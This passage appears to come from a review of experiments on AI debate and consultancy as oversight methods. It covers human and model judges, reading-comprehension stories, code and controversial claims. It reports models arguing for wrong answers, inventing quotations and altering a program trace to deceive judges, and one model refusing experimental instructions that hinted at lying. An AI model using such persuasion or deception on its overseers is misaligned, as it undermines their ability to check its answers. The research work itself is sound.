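| Weaker | Second | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| Weaker | Second | Snippets and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
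| Stronger | First | Snippets | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
| Stronger | First | Snippets and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |
| Stronger | Second | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| Stronger | Second | Snippets and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

Under the weaker incentive, judges who read arguments gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones. They were also more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. Under the stronger incentive, arguments made judges slightly more likely to abstain, and the answers they did give were as accurate as those of judges with snippets alone. This may be because arguments create weak convictions, which do harm only if the judge acts on them. But the stronger incentive came later in the experiment, along with a reminder that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly, so practice and the reminder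 may have contributed to the change.

The counter-arguments themselves had almost no effect. Under the stronger incentive, judges who read them answered 60.6 percent of questions correctly at the first judgment and 64.7 percent at the second. Judges who saw only snippets improved almost as much, from 63.3 to 66.7 percent, so most of the improvement came from a second look at the question, perhaps with a few more snippets. Under the weaker incentive, neither group improved.

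Parrish and colleagues tested these differences with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each judge's results across the conditions to determine whether the average difference is large relative to how much it varies from judge to judge. When they left out abstentions, they found no significant effect of the arguments, the second round or the incentives, and no sign that any of these changed the effect of another. When they used all seven positions of the slider, only the incentives had a significant effect (F(1,12) = 13.2, p < 0.01). The 12 is one less than the number of judges, so the analysis included 13 people, although 16 had qualified for the main experiment.

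Thirteen judges are too few to detect a small effect unless nearly all of them respond the same way, so the analysis does not establish that arguments make no difference. It is compatible with a small loss, which the raw percentages show, and perhaps with a small gain.

### Possible reasons for the missing benefit

The arguments were fairly well written. For four of the stories, members of the research team scored each argument out of ten according to whether they could think of a more convincing one. Average scores ranged from 7.1 for counter-arguments supporting incorrect answers to 7.9 for those supporting correct ones. The team also found that about 90 percent of counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85 percent of those for incorrect ones, responded to the arguments they were meant to answer. The two-turn study therefore ruled out the explanation that the two sides were ignoring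 each other, and the result stayed the same.

It did not test what happens when the exchange can continue, since nobody replied to the counter-arguments. Michael and colleagues argue that debaters have more reason to avoid lying when a further round is always possible, and that judges then have more reason to trust a claim that survives. Some later evidence suggests that rebuttals matter less than this argument implies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found judges equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates between models trained to debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference on code and logic problems. Both studies used language models as judges, and neither let the debate continue until the judge was satisfied.

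Lack of reading time is a poor explanation for the two-turn result. Five minutes was much longer than the selected judges had needed in the pilot, and arguments still did not help. However, extra time also lets judges read more of the story, which improves the baseline the arguments are compared with.

Michael and colleagues suggest that the main problem may be that judges gave the arguments little attention because they learned more from skimming the story. (They describe both studies as giving judges 90 seconds, but the two-turn study gave them five minutes.) The single-turn figures partly support this. With two options, guessing gives 50 percent, and judges with only the passage reached 68 percent, so skimming had already provided 18 points that debate could otherwise have supplied. When Khan and colleagues hid the passage, human judges went from 60 percent without help to 88 percent with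 debate.

Judges who skimmed the passage still had room to improve. In the single-turn study, they reached about 73 percent accuracy with snippets, compared with the 89 percent that Pang and colleagues found for the majority answer of untimed readers. Good arguments could have closed this gap of some 16 points, but they didn't raise accuracy at all. The remaining questions may have been unusually hard to argue about, because judges who could search the story had probably already settled many of the disputes that a single quotation resolves.

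A separate experiment shows that people who can see the passage can still benefit a great deal from unreliable help. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes with a *QuALITY* story and a chat window for questioning a language model that had the text. Working alone, participants chose the correct answer from four options 48.6 percent of the time. With the model they reached 76.8 percent, well above the 59.2 percent that the model scored when asked directly. The gain over working alone is much larger than the effect of snippets in the single-turn study, even though these participants had more time to find the evidence themselves.

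The two results differ for several reasons. The model was meant to help, whereas half of the writers were trying to win with a wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues also used a random sample of questions, not only hard ones, and each question had four options, so there was more to gain. Their results come from only four people. They excluded a fifth, apparently a talented speed reader, who scored 89 percent with five minutes to read the story and no help.

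The participants' notes suggest another reason. Participants could ask the model about whatever they were unsure of, and one of them found that the most reliable method was to ask a question and then request a quotation containing the answer. Even when the model only paraphrased the text, it often mentioned a specific term that they could search for. In both studies by Parrish and colleagues, the arguments were written before the judge started reading, so if neither side had addressed the point that puzzled the judge, nobody could explain it. Counter-arguments did not remove this limitation, because they were also written in advance.

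In pilot debates where judges could not speak, Michael and colleagues found that some judges had basic confusions that neither debater addressed. But in preliminary tests with a model as the judge, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy. Parrish and colleagues did not compare judges who could ask questions with judges who could not, so their results do not show how much this mattered.

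The results also depend on the baseline. A writer who had read the story selected the snippets to support one side, and finding such evidence is one of a debater's main tasks in an ordinary debate. Both studies also gave the snippets to the comparison group, so the headline result concerns only the prose around them. In the single-turn study, judges given both snippets and arguments did better than judges with the passage alone in all three groups of questions, by 3.7, 1.0 and 5.2 points. That is a modest benefit from debate as a whole, and it came from the snippets. The two-turn study could not repeat the comparison because it had no passage-only condition.

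Bowman and colleagues' participants also used their model mainly to find quotations, and found it less helpful on questions of interpretation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* draws a similar conclusion from the earlier experiments on reading comprehension. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, so some of it probably comes from retrieving evidence rather than from helping the judge check an answer.

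### How far the conclusion reaches

The abstract of the two-turn paper concludes that "debate is not a helpful format" for reading-comprehension questions. The paper's final section is more cautious, saying that the advantages of debate "may not translate" to reading comprehension and that debate might still help elsewhere, for example on highly technical tasks. In the single-turn paper, Parrish and colleagues wrote that their study was not strong evidence against the broader usefulness of the approach.

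The data support a narrower claim than the abstract's. When judges can look at the story and already have snippets from both sides, one or two rounds of arguments written in advance do not noticeably improve their answers. This held for two quite different groups of judges, with time limits of 90 seconds and five minutes. In every comparison, judges who also saw arguments answered correctly slightly less often than judges who saw only snippets. Because the differences are small and the comparisons share questions and judges, this is weak evidence that arguments do harm, but better evidence against a large benefit.

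The experiments cannot show that debate is unhelpful to a judge who has no access to the text, because every judge in the main experiments had access to it. In the two-turn pilot, judges answered from the arguments and snippets before they could open the passage, but the paper reports only how long they took, not how often they were right. Their accuracy would have been the closest thing to a hidden-passage result from the same team with the same arguments.

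Neither study tested consultancy or any other setup with a single adviser, so they also cannot show whether having an opponent protects the judge. On every question, a paid writer made the best case they could for a wrong answer, and judges who read it alongside the opposing case scored only a few points lower. The same argument, unopposed, might have lowered their scores much more. Debate could be useful in that way even if judges would do just as well with the snippets alone, because in practice a judge may not be able to get honest evidence without also hearing from the system that selected it.

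The studies also mix the two kinds of question that theory distinguishes. Parrish and colleagues noticed the difference while reading the arguments. On some questions, one answer was plainly false, and the writer defending it was at a strong disadvantage against an opponent who could cite facts. On others, such as questions about a story's mood, both answers were partly defensible and the two sides were about equally convincing. The researchers suspected that these interpretive questions made reading comprehension especially difficult for debate, but they did not report judges' accuracy separately for each kind. Harm on interpretive questions could therefore have cancelled out a benefit on factual ones. The single-turn arguments and judgments are public, so other researchers could sort the questions by kind and check.

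## Experiments in which the passage was hidden from the judge

In these experiments, judges could not read the story and learned about it only from the debaters. Michael and colleagues ran such debates between people in 2023, and Khan and colleagues ran them between language models the following winter. Both groups found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. This reversed the result of the 2022 studies, but the reason for the reversal is less clear, because hiding the passage was only one of several changes from those studies.

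### Debates between people

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, 19 people took turns debating and judging. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and consultants could write and quote twice as much. In some sessions GPT-4, an OpenAI model released that year, replaced the human debaters or consultant, but the judge was always human.

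| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters | −1.16 |

Judges started close to even odds, and the researchers estimated the ceiling on accuracy at 92.5 percent. Human debate closed about 80 percent of the gap between guessing and that ceiling, and human consultancy closed about 56 percent.

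Michael and colleagues also describe debates as 68 percent of the length of consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds (2.7 to 4.0). Debaters used more of the space in each round than consultants did, so the average debate was only about a tenth shorter in characters. The difference in evidence was larger, with judges seeing 3.5 percent of an average story in a debate and 5.8 percent in a consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants had to quote more because judges had no reason to trust their unsupported claims, whereas a claim in a debate gains some credibility if a well-informed opponent doesn't refute it.

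The benefit looks smaller when measured by the score that judges were trying to maximise. A judge who stopped at once with 50 percent on each answer would have scored −1, which is better than the average for human consultancy and only slightly worse than the average for human debate. Judges lost points mainly by being too sure of wrong answers. If they had always stated 84 percent confidence and been right 84 percent of the time, they would have averaged about −0.63 before the penalty for continuing. But when judges of human debates put at least 95 percent on an answer, they were right only 88 percent of the time. A judge who puts 99 percent on the wrong answer loses more than six points.

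### How large is the effect?

The difference between 84 and 74 percent is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). With samples of this size, the data are consistent with a true advantage of anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader argued that the result was effectively negative because only one pair of formats differed significantly in accuracy. The reader had not checked whether the researchers had corrected for multiple comparisons. Although not optimistic about debate, the reader had expected a larger effect.

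One of the paper's authors replied that human debate against human consultancy was the main comparison from the start, and that the team had not corrected for the other comparisons. Each human debate took about two hours of people's time, which kept the sample small. The stories take only about half an hour to read, so the debaters did not know much more than the judge. A patient judge can also keep questioning a dishonest consultant, which makes consultancy a fairly strong baseline. The author thought the result should be read as a trade-off between accuracy and effort.

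A second author added that the two of them had judged 36 human debates without a mistake, and guessed that more careful judges could reach at least 90 percent. Judges with an accuracy of 84 percent would get 36 verdicts right in a row only about once in 500 attempts, so these two were probably better than average. But they were also the best judges in the study, and people who pick out the best performers after seeing the results tend to overestimate their skill.

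The reply about the main comparison addresses the suspicion that the team had searched for a significant difference, but it doesn't make the estimate more precise. Michael and colleagues also did not assign sessions to the formats at random. They began collecting human debates in February 2023, devised consultancy in June and added GPT-4 in July, and the pool of participants changed over that period. The gap remained barely significant (p = 0.049) when they used a statistical model to adjust for differences between judges. Many participants had months of practice at judging by the time consultancies began, which should have helped them judge consultancies too, although they were new to questioning a consultant.

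### Better debaters and better liars

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Much of this was due to GPT-4's poor debating. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did. In debates, 35 percent of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 percent for human debaters. Judges also rated it worse at responding to its opponent.

GPT-4 was even worse at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and 74 percent of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could catch GPT-4 in an obvious lie or get it to give good arguments for the other answer. When the consultant was honest, judges had no lie to find, so they always had some doubt. Dishonest human consultants, by contrast, fooled their judges 40 percent of the time.

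Replacing GPT-4 with human debaters and consultants raised accuracy in debate from 78 to 84 percent and lowered it in consultancy from 80 to 74 percent. Michael later took this as a reason to use debate once models argue well enough for the difference to matter. The theory predicts this pattern, but neither change is statistically significant on its own. The pattern also comes from comparing two kinds of debater, people and GPT-4, that differ in more than skill.

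Khan and colleagues could test the pattern more thoroughly because their debaters were all models, whose persuasiveness they could vary. The most persuasive was GPT-4-Turbo, then a new model. It wrote 16 versions of its argument for each turn. Another copy of the model, which had not read the story, estimated how likely each version was to convince a judge, and the debater used the highest-rated one.

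Khan and colleagues then ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from several models with different amounts of this selection. Each debater argued both sides of every question, so a high win rate reflected general persuasiveness rather than being given the right answers. A developer can measure win rates without knowing which answers are right. They converted the win rates into Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of games.

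Debaters won more often when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their rating. In debates between two copies of the same model on a separate set of questions, judges were more accurate when the model had a higher rating. By contrast, judges made more mistakes as consultants became more persuasive, because selection improved the consultants' arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones.

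These results came from model judges. Khan and colleagues also ran a smaller test with human judges, using two lower-rated debaters, and accuracy was lower than in any of their experiments with GPT-4 models. Accuracy was very similar with both debaters despite a large gap in their ratings, so people and models probably differ in what persuades them.

Persuasiveness in this experiment also partly reflected skill at quoting. Higher-rated debaters used more and longer genuine quotations, while lower-rated ones were more likely to invent quotations. The trend may therefore show mainly that judges do better when both sides supply more real evidence. Choosing the best of 16 drafts also optimises a debater only mildly, and the models had already been trained in ways that favour honesty. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work with models that set out to deceive. Later experiments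 trained debaters to win debates on the same kind of question, which rewards any successful tactic much more strongly than choosing among drafts does.

### Model debaters with human and model judges

Because language models can invent quotations, Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a tool that checked them. When a debater marked text as a quotation, the tool looked for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The transcript labelled each quotation as verified or unverified, and judges were instructed to trust only verified ones. Some model judges believed unverified quotations anyway. The tool also did not check context, so a debater could still quote a sentence and leave out a following sentence that changed its meaning.

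Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their verdicts best. They did not select judges by accuracy, because a developer who needs debate would not have the right answers. In the main test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo scored highest among the model judges.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | With the text |
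|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (earlier readers) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Newer models have replaced all of those in the study, so the model scores show how systems from 2023 performed. The choice of judge made a large difference. Debate closed about 60 percent of the gap between GPT-4-Turbo's unaided accuracy and its accuracy with the text, and weaker model judges gained less. Consultancy hardly helped even GPT-4-Turbo. Model judges also had biases that the researchers had to work around, such as preferring longer arguments and changing their verdict when the two answers swapped places.

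The same calculation suggests that debate closed 97 percent of the gap for human judges, but its inputs come from different sets of questions. The unaided accuracy comes from a separate set of 24 questions. The accuracy with the text comes from the readers who checked *QuALITY*'s hard questions for Pang and colleagues, and Khan and colleagues expected people to do better than that on the more carefully filtered questions in their own study. If people with the text scored 95 percent on those questions, debate would have closed 80 percent of the gap, which is close to the estimate for human debaters in the 2023 study.

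Debate's advantage over consultancy is better established. It was significant both when judges could ask questions during the exchange (p = 0.048) and when they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001). Before the main test, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with different prompts, models and argument lengths. Across all eight experiments, people judging finished debates were right between 86 and 92 percent of the time, and debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both. Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* reports a small replication with debaters that had not been optimised for persuasiveness, but this was a course project and adds little evidence.

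Judges also had a reasonable sense of when to trust a debate. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75 percent confidence, they kept 65 percent of the questions, and judges were right on 94 percent of these. Pooling six people's verdicts on each question, with more weight given to confident verdicts, raised accuracy to as much as 98 percent. This fits the theory that extra judges can average out random mistakes. It also suggests that few of these questions misled most judges.

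### Where the wrong verdicts came from

Both groups went through the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often with several labels for one session.

| Cause | Michael and colleagues: debates | Michael and colleagues: consultancies | Khan and colleagues: debates | Khan and colleagues: consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The honest side used the evidence badly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
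| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |
| The judge missed something | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| The honest side did not answer its opponent | 21% | 0% | 26% | – |
| The judge followed a wrong intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| The text only implied the right answer | 4% | 8% | 14% | 4% |

The 2023 percentages come from about 25 wrong verdicts in each format, so 46 percent is about 11 debates and 52 percent is about 13 consultancies. Khan and colleagues had 161 wrong verdicts in all and found the same two leading causes.

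Michael and colleagues argue that greater skill should make these errors rarer in debate but more common in consultancy. An honest debater who overlooked the decisive quotation could have found it with more skill. In consultancy, the usual problem was that a dishonest adviser kept the decisive quotation from the judge, which a more skilled adviser should do better. The weakness of this argument is that dishonest debaters would improve too. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their analysis could not detect opportunities dishonest debaters missed, because that would require inventing a better lie and guessing whether the judge would have believed it.

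The participants' advice to one another shows how hard it was to question a consultant. Judges learned to ask for the lines around a quotation, or for two long extracts from opposite ends of the story. They also learned to describe how the other answer might be true and have the consultant disprove it. But when a judge asked for evidence against the consultant's answer, a dishonest consultant could reply that there was none. An honest consultant would often have to say the same, so the judge learned very little from the reply. In a debate, an opponent who had read the story would have quoted the missing evidence.

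Some of the judges' mistakes should be easy to prevent. In a third of the wrong verdicts on human debates, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after switching to the other answer, before either debater could respond to the judge's reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in these cases. Khan and colleagues fixed the length of their debates at three rounds partly for this reason.

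Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in the 2023 debates, as theory predicts for short stories. Questions of interpretation did cause trouble. Khan and colleagues judged that in 26 percent of the wrong verdicts on debates, the right answer was hard to show with quotations. That is a large share, given that they had kept only questions that careful readers had all answered correctly and rated as unambiguous.

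### Comparing the designs

The hidden-passage studies differ from the 2022 studies in almost every part of the design.

| Feature | Single-turn study (Parrish and colleagues) | Two-turn study (Parrish and colleagues) | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the text | Whole story for 90 seconds | Whole story for up to five minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
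| Exchange | One argument per side | One argument and one rebuttal per side | Rounds until the judge stops | Three rounds |
| Judge's questions | None | None | After every round | In one of two versions |
| Debaters | Paid writers | Paid writers | Mostly experienced student debaters; also GPT-4 | Language models, optimised to persuade |
| Quotation | Snippets that the judge could find in the story | Snippets that the judge could find in the story | Extracts marked as verbatim | Extracts checked by a program |
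| Main baseline | The passage with the same snippets | The passage with snippets | Consultancy | Consultancy and unaided judging |

A few of these differences probably matter little. Every study gave judges authentic extracts from the story, so the extracts alone cannot explain the reversal. Khan and colleagues compared debates with and without questions from the judge and found that judges were equally accurate in both. Human debaters may make better use of a judge's questions than the models of 2023 did, but nobody has made the same comparison with human debaters.

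The effect of the number of rounds is less certain. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds for model judges. GPT-4-Turbo did no better with more rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, did clearly worse after the second. The researchers did not run an equivalent test with human judges. They also gave every debate a fixed length, so the argument that debaters lie less when the exchange can always continue remains untested.

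The debaters' skill can't be the whole explanation either. GPT-4 debated badly in the 2023 study, yet the accuracy of those judging its debates rose from about 50 percent to 78 percent. The writers in the 2022 studies were quite capable by comparison, but their arguments didn't improve judges' accuracy.

Access to the text is the most obvious explanation for the different results, but it readily explains only why debate helped more when the story was hidden. Judges who could skim the story had less to gain from debaters. Judges in the hidden-passage studies also finished with higher accuracy, reaching 84 and 88 percent without the story, while judges in the single-turn study reached only about 72 percent with the story, the snippets and the arguments. Hiding the story shouldn't by itself raise accuracy, unless, as Michael and colleagues suspect, skimming it had kept judges from paying attention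 to the arguments.

The difference could also come from the judges and the questions. The single-turn study used online workers under time pressure, while the later judges had more training and could take as long as they liked. Both later studies left out questions that any careful reader had answered wrongly, which probably removed many questions where both answers were partly defensible. Michael and colleagues warn that the scores can't be compared directly because they chose questions differently. None of the four studies used the same questions, debates and judges with the story visible and with it hidden, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of hiding it.

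### Is debate only finding the evidence?

The last row of the table, which shows what debate was compared with, matters most for interpreting the results. In the 2022 studies, the comparison group saw both sides' snippets. The hidden-passage studies instead compared a whole debate, including its quotations, with a consultancy or with no help at all. Debate's large gains in the hidden-passage studies might therefore come mostly from the debaters retrieving evidence for the judge.

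Khan and colleagues came close to testing this in one experiment, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. They compared debates containing only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy because the debater with the wrong answer benefited more from being able to explain. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their other experiments because people would find such debates more natural to read.

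Judges in the 2022 studies also did slightly worse when they saw arguments as well as snippets. The hidden-passage and visible-passage results therefore no longer conflict when both use the same comparison, which suggests that much of the apparent reversal comes from the choice of baseline. The main uncertainty is that the judge in the hidden-passage comparison was a model from 2023, which may have been easier to mislead with prose than a person. No human judges in either hidden-passage study saw the quotations alone. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, however, 81 percent of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations.

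Even if the objection is right about the arguments, judges still need the opponent. Human consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, but their judges were less accurate. Judges needed someone with a reason to quote what the other side would leave out, and a debate made up only of quotations still provides that. A neutral search tool might work as well, but a supervisor would first have to know that it was neutral.

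How much this limits debate depends on the task. If a supervisor has more documents than anyone can read, two opponents could help by searching them for decisive passages. Michael and colleagues consider it promising that judges needed so little of each story. When the judge has all the relevant information but cannot follow the reasoning, the debaters may have nothing to retrieve. Khan and colleagues first tried debate on general-knowledge and science questions with no hidden text and had no success, which is partly why they chose *QuALITY*.

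### Letting the adviser choose the answer

Consultancy may also be too easy to beat, since half of its advisers must argue for a wrong answer. It still had some value as a baseline in the study by Khan and colleagues, where people did much better with it than unaided. But a supervisor deciding whether to adopt debate would want to know whether debate helps more than an adviser that chooses its own answer.

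Roger argues in *Open consultancy* that an adviser would sometimes give the right answer even if it were trying to mislead the judge. In his proposal, developers train an adviser to pick an answer and justify it, and reward it according to how likely the judge thinks that answer is to be correct. After training, they use whichever answer the adviser picks. If the best argument for the right answer is more convincing than the best argument for the wrong one, the adviser earns the most reward by telling the truth.

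For example, suppose a judge would be 70 percent confident in the right answer after reading only the best argument for it, and 60 percent confident in the wrong answer after reading only the best argument for that. In ordinary consultancy, the judge would accept whichever answer was argued for and be right half the time. An open consultant would always choose the right answer, because arguing for it earns more. If the percentages were reversed, an open consultant could choose the wrong answer every time, while the judge in ordinary consultancy would still be right half the time.

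The 2023 results suggest that a consultant free to choose would usually do better with the truth on those stories. Dishonest human consultants convinced their judges 40 percent of the time. Overall accuracy was 74 percent, so honest ones must have succeeded about 88 percent of the time, assuming an even split between the two. These are averages, though, and an adviser that knew which questions favoured a lie could lie only on those.

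Roger uses three toy models to show how open consultancy could outperform debate as well.

Suppose a judge scores arguments out of 100. Arguments for right answers average 51 and those for wrong answers 49, but scores vary unpredictably, with a standard deviation of 20. In a debate, the judge sides with whichever argument scores higher, and is right only about 53 percent of the time. An open consultant can't predict the noise, so its best choice on every question is the right answer, which has the higher average. To reach 95 percent accuracy with debate, a supervisor would have to average the scores from more than 500 independent debates on each question. Training an open consultant averages the scores across many questions instead.

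Suppose the judge understands only Spanish, and one text in a hundred is in Spanish. A Spanish quotation for the right answer convinces the judge completely, while a quotation in any other language leaves the judge at 50 percent. Debate then leads the judge to the right answer 50.5 percent of the time. An open consultant that does not know about the language problem sees the judge occasionally recognise the truth for no apparent reason, so it should always argue for the right answer in case this is one of those occasions.

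Some mathematical claims can be settled only by a long calculation whose result nobody can guess in advance. A debater assigned an answer to defend has little reason to show the calculation, because half the time it will support the opponent. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then choose which answer to defend.

In the first two models, the truth is more convincing on average and the adviser cannot tell when a lie would work better. The noisy-judge model also assumes that an argument is equally convincing whether the judge sees it alone or next to the opposing argument. A debate researcher objected to this in a comment on the post, because the purpose of debate is to compare arguments. A consultant could give a layperson a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, or that it is irrational, and the layperson might accept either. In a debate, the two sides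 would attack each other's reasoning and the judge could accept only one. Roger agreed that such interactions often matter and that debate would probably do better with very capable systems, but he thought only experiments could show for which tasks.

Another researcher, who had used the ordinary version in experiments, replied that an adviser's freedom to choose is not specific to consultancy. A model trained through debate would also choose the answer it expected to win with and defend it against the next most promising one, so open consultancy should be compared with this open form of debate. The researcher also defended assigning answers at random, and argued that when both methods start at even odds, a judge can't score well just by agreeing, which makes it easier to measure how much information each method gives.

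Roger accepted both points. He agreed that ordinary consultancy is useful for finding out whether a debate procedure works, but a developer choosing among ways to use an untrusted expert needs to compare debate with the best alternative. He gave a 70 percent probability that open consultancy would beat debate on *QuALITY* if developers trained the adviser through rewards. Neither hidden-passage study tested this. Kenton and colleagues later ran experiments with open consultancy, but they used models as judges and did not train the adviser in this way.

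## Human judges on code, science and public controversies

In the story experiments, a judge could have caught up with the debaters by reading for half an hour. Someone who can't program learns much less from seeing a whole program, and someone who distrusts vaccines may reject the right evidence even after seeing it. One team tried debate with judges who couldn't program and stopped after two pilots. Two other teams asked people about factual claims and found that they judged more accurately after a debate, although the gains were smaller than those with stories the judges couldn't read.

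### Code and judges who cannot program

Researchers at New York University showed judges with no programming experience a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and asked which output the function would produce. The judges could see all of the code and use a search engine. The team wanted to test debate when judges lacked understanding, not just information.

In principle, code suits debate well. A program runs in steps, so two debaters who disagree about its output must also disagree about some earlier step, such as the value of a variable after the second pass through a loop. They can narrow the dispute to one line, much as Alice and Bob narrowed theirs to one number. A person who has never programmed can probably work out what that line does to a number once someone explains the notation.

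Each pilot had five judges, who had previously judged story debates for Khan and colleagues. Together they judged ten debates and ten consultancies on the same four questions. In the first pilot, the debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4 Turbo, and the functions came from HumanEval, a collection of fairly easy programming problems. In the second, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus argued about much harder problems from the APPS collection.

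On the easy problems, the models could not argue competently for the wrong output. On the hard ones, they made so many mistakes on both sides that even the debater with the right answer was an unreliable expert. Claude 3 Opus also refused to cooperate when its instructions hinted at lying, so the team had to remove all such wording. In the second pilot, the researchers gave the dishonest side a record of the program's run that another copy of the model had altered to fit the wrong output. This made little difference, and the team dropped the project in that form.

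The researcher who reported the pilots did not consider them a negative result for debate. Judges had done well even with a single consultant, so dishonest consultants seldom fooled them. The experiment was meant to represent a system that could exploit people's ignorance, and an opposing debater adds little when the judge can already recognize the lie. Each pilot also had only ten sessions per format, too few to detect a moderate difference between debate and consultancy.

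Judges also used the search engine surprisingly little, visiting less than one website per session on average. One reader suggested that a judge could ask both debaters what to look up. This would give judges some protection against invented facts, as verified quotations do in the story experiments.

The models in these pilots date from early 2024. Newer ones are much better at programming, so honest debaters should now make fewer mistakes on the harder problems. It may still be difficult to get a model to defend a wrong output well, and if the wrong answer can't be plausibly defended, the experiment is a weak test of debate.

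### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which judges already had opinions. They surveyed 650 people in the United States about the origin of COVID-19, vaccines and masks, and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked all 121 claims against scientific articles.

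A judge first marked a claim as true or false and gave a confidence rating. The judge then had three rounds of discussion with either two debaters or one consultant, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and could ask questions before answering again. The debaters and consultants could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side, but judges could not open these sources. Each format had 448 sessions.

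| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Overall, judges were ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01). The gap was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptical judges, where it was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, although Rahman and colleagues describe the benefit as greatest for mainstream judges. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. That contrast may itself be due to chance, since a test of whether the effect of debate depended on the judge's views was not significant (p = 0.13).

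The two groups also started with nearly the same accuracy, so being sceptical about COVID-19 in general hardly affected how often a person was right about these claims. For example, a person who trusts masks may be just as wrong about cloth masks as a person who doesn't. The comparison between groups is therefore a weak test of whether debate can overcome a mistaken belief.

Judges' confidence in their first answers is a better test. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5 percent of those with low confidence, 50 percent of those with moderate confidence and 33.3 percent of those with high confidence. Consultancy corrected 41.9 percent of the highly confident group, though the difference from debate could easily be due to chance.

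When a single consultant disagreed with a judge's first answer, the judge switched about 60 percent of the time. The reported results imply that judges sided with consultants who argued for the wrong answer at the end of 63 percent of sessions, whereas dishonest human consultants in the 2023 story experiments fooled 40 percent of their judges. The later judges had only three rounds and no way to check a source, which may explain much of the difference.

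Rahman and colleagues also measured how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. Judges averaged 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Answering every question with 50 percent confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges' average after consultancies and only slightly worse than their average after debates.

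An early version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested climate claims only with model judges. The abstract of the later conference version also reports results for human judges, with debate leading consultancy by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate claims. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate was presumably around 4. The 10-point result comes from 896 sessions, but only 68 people took part and each judged several claims, so it is less certain than a result from 896 independent judgments would be.

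### Ten topics in science and technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten topics that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and synthetic embryos. They wrote a true and a false general statement about each topic, and then ten narrower pairs of statements to debate. They recruited people online, told them not to look anything up, and kept 507 after quality checks. Each person judged only one session, so nobody improved with practice. Claude Opus 4.5, a more recent Anthropic model, played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

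One question was about United States policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest when the idea proved unworkable. People who believe that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will prefer the false statement. The debater on that side also had to defend that belief, and argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

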